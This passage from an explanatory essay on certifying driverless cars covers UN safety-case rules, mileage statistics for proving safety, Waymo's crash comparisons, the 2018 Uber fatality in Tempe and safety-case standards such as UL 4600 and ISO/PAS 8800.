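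The rules require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, describe the operational design domain, show that its simulations are credible, and monitor the cars in service. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

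The general standard is the performance of a competent and careful human driver, and it sets no numerical threshold. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No test can show this for every street and every kind of weather, so an inspector has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that guidance on how to make that judgement was still a draft, due for review in September.

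Even the terms are difficult to define. In May an expert proposed that "other road user" should include animals, and some colleagues asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question.

A driverless car could be approved under these rules without anyone having traced its network's weights to requirements. In Europe, as in America, the case for a driverless car has to rest largely on how it performs and on its maker's argument from that performance.

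### How far must a car drive to prove itself?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free testing, 95% confidence requires

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

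without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

These distances are long for a company that wants to launch a product, but aviation's standards would require far more. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate under human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the customary limit for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. A fleet of several thousand taxis can drive hundreds of millions of miles in a few years, but it could not come close to the billions of hours needed to demonstrate aviation's limit.

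### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's total is almost 275 million miles, but the company doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says that distance is too short for a statistically significant one. It compares more common outcomes with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives the results to the end of June 2026. The numbers of crashes are derived from the reductions Waymo publishes. The ranges are calculated here from those numbers with the Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses, and ignore any uncertainty about the human drivers.

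| Crashes that caused | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag to open in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The comparison includes crashes that another driver caused, and the improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and in 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. The front-to-rear crashes include some in which another car ran into the back of a Waymo, which better perception can't always prevent.

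The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. They exclude freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 crashes per million miles would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are. Waymo counts crashed vehicles both for its own cars and for the human drivers it compares them with.

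All this is Waymo's own analysis, though anyone can check the crashes against the reports it files with NHTSA. The latest peer-reviewed version, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of it reports 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 82% fewer to cyclists, similar to the newer figures. Ibrahim reports in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims than for people driving fairly new cars. Newer vehicles are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

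There is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis have injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same streets. But the standard in the UN rules is a competent and careful driver, which is a higher bar because average drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver in simulations. It can't make the same comparison with real crash rates, because nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive.

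### Deaths, new cities and new software

At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. An equally deadly fleet would still have a one-in-five chance of at most one death. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but a driverless car could in principle have few crashes and still make a rare kind of mistake that kills.

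Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, so simulating them can't reveal a kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

The miles are also spread thinly across cities. As of an earlier update, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance Waymo had driven in Atlanta, and Waymo had none (CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the figure). Drivers no safer than average would have had a 30% chance of having none. By the end of June the expected number had risen to 1.9, which lowers that chance to 15%. Injuries of any kind are more informative because they are more common. Waymo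 had about 7 in Atlanta, compared with an expected 56 for human drivers.

None of the five areas gets much snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways. A good record in those areas provides little evidence about driving in Chicago in January, just as Daedalean's pictures of 14 airports provided little evidence about new runways.

Software updates raise the same problem. The 271.3 million miles combine every version of the software that has driven without a person at the wheel, and the Congressional Research Service points out that an updated system may perform differently from earlier ones. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week. If it installed a new version that doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number over six weeks would rise from 0.27 to 0.53, and the chance of seeing none would still be 59%. If injury crashes doubled too, they would show the change much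 sooner, because their expected number over the same period would rise from 16 to 32.

Waymo accepts that past crashes cannot show whether a new version is safe enough. It tests each candidate against internal criteria and uses its safety case to decide whether to release it.

### The crash in Tempe

Evidence from miles driven also comes only after cars are on the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

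| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes unknown | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
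| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in less than 30 metres. The software could have determined that something was moving steadily across the road without identifying what it was.

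But each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it treated unknown objects without a position history as stationary. The designers had also not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Even if a more accurate network had classified her as a pedestrian, the software would still not have predicted that she would cross there.

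The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making the car brake hard. If full braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would apply it. Otherwise it would slow down gently and sound an alarm for the person at the wheel. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have reduced the speed to about 17 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

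Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter, and the braking system prevented the collision in 17.

That left the employee as the fallback. She had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor risk assessment and its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

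Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, removed the one-second delay, and left Volvo's braking system on. According to Uber's own simulation, the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The network's errors were only part of the problem. A test of the network alone would have counted some wrong labels, but whether a wrong label is harmless or fatal depends on the software that uses it, as it did with the runway signs that a network missed in several pictures in a row. The false alarms also mattered, because they were the reason for the delay.

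### What a safety case has to contain

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. For the Tempe test, part of one might have looked like this:

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
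|---|---|
| The car stops in time for people who cross away from a crosswalk | Track tests at night, including someone with a bicycle |
| A change of classification does not delay braking | Replays in which testers make the label change at the worst moment |
| The one-second delay does not add to the danger | A comparison of the collisions it causes with those that false braking would cause |
| The person at the wheel takes over when the software fails | Measurements of attention over a whole shift, not only in training |

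Nobody could have supported the second claim with the software Uber was using. Writing it down would at least have prompted someone to look.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, sets out how to write such a case for an autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to address, and an assessor checks whether the case deals with them properly. It doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum crash rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that would show if a claim is false. For the last claim in the table, the company might record how often a supervisor looks away for more than two seconds. If the figure exceeds its limit, the argument no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

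This requirement is weaker than DO-178C's, because the developer chooses the argument. It also suits learned components better, since the developer can use crash data, simulations and monitors where traceability is impossible.

The international specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the learned components themselves. It builds on two earlier car standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough, such as a camera network that fails in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements for the component, training and test data, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. A company can use it to support the part of a safety case that concerns the learned component.

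SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), known as J3321, is narrower. It covers only verification and validation, and it is an information report with no mandatory requirements. It adds attention to learned tools that are not installed in the car, such as programs that label training pictures or generate test scenarios. If a language model writes the scenarios and always puts pedestrians on crosswalks, the software can pass every test and still make no allowance for pedestrians elsewhere, the same gap that Uber's software had. J3321 therefore calls for additional verification of these tools' output.

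### Can a safety case be written to persuade?

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that people who try to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it is not. She would prefer engineers to try to show that it is unsafe.

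This has happened with a conventional aircraft. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards on its list unresolved when it handed over its work.

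Learned components make it easier to fall into the same error. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI systems with people or older systems that were never certified, so they argue more from comparison and statistics than from deduction. A company that argues this way makes many choices, such as which drivers to compare its cars with and which roads to leave out. Even if each choice is reasonable, together they can favour the product.

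Supporters of safety cases reply that someone independent should review each case. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, although the assessor may work for the same company. The UN rules go further by letting authorities audit the manufacturer and demand more tests.

The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do its job properly. A useful reviewer needs access to the raw test results, enough time to look for counterexamples, and the power to refuse approval. Type-approval authorities have that power. In the United States, outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with NHTSA's records, but no federal standard requires the company to get a reviewer's consent before releasing new driving software.
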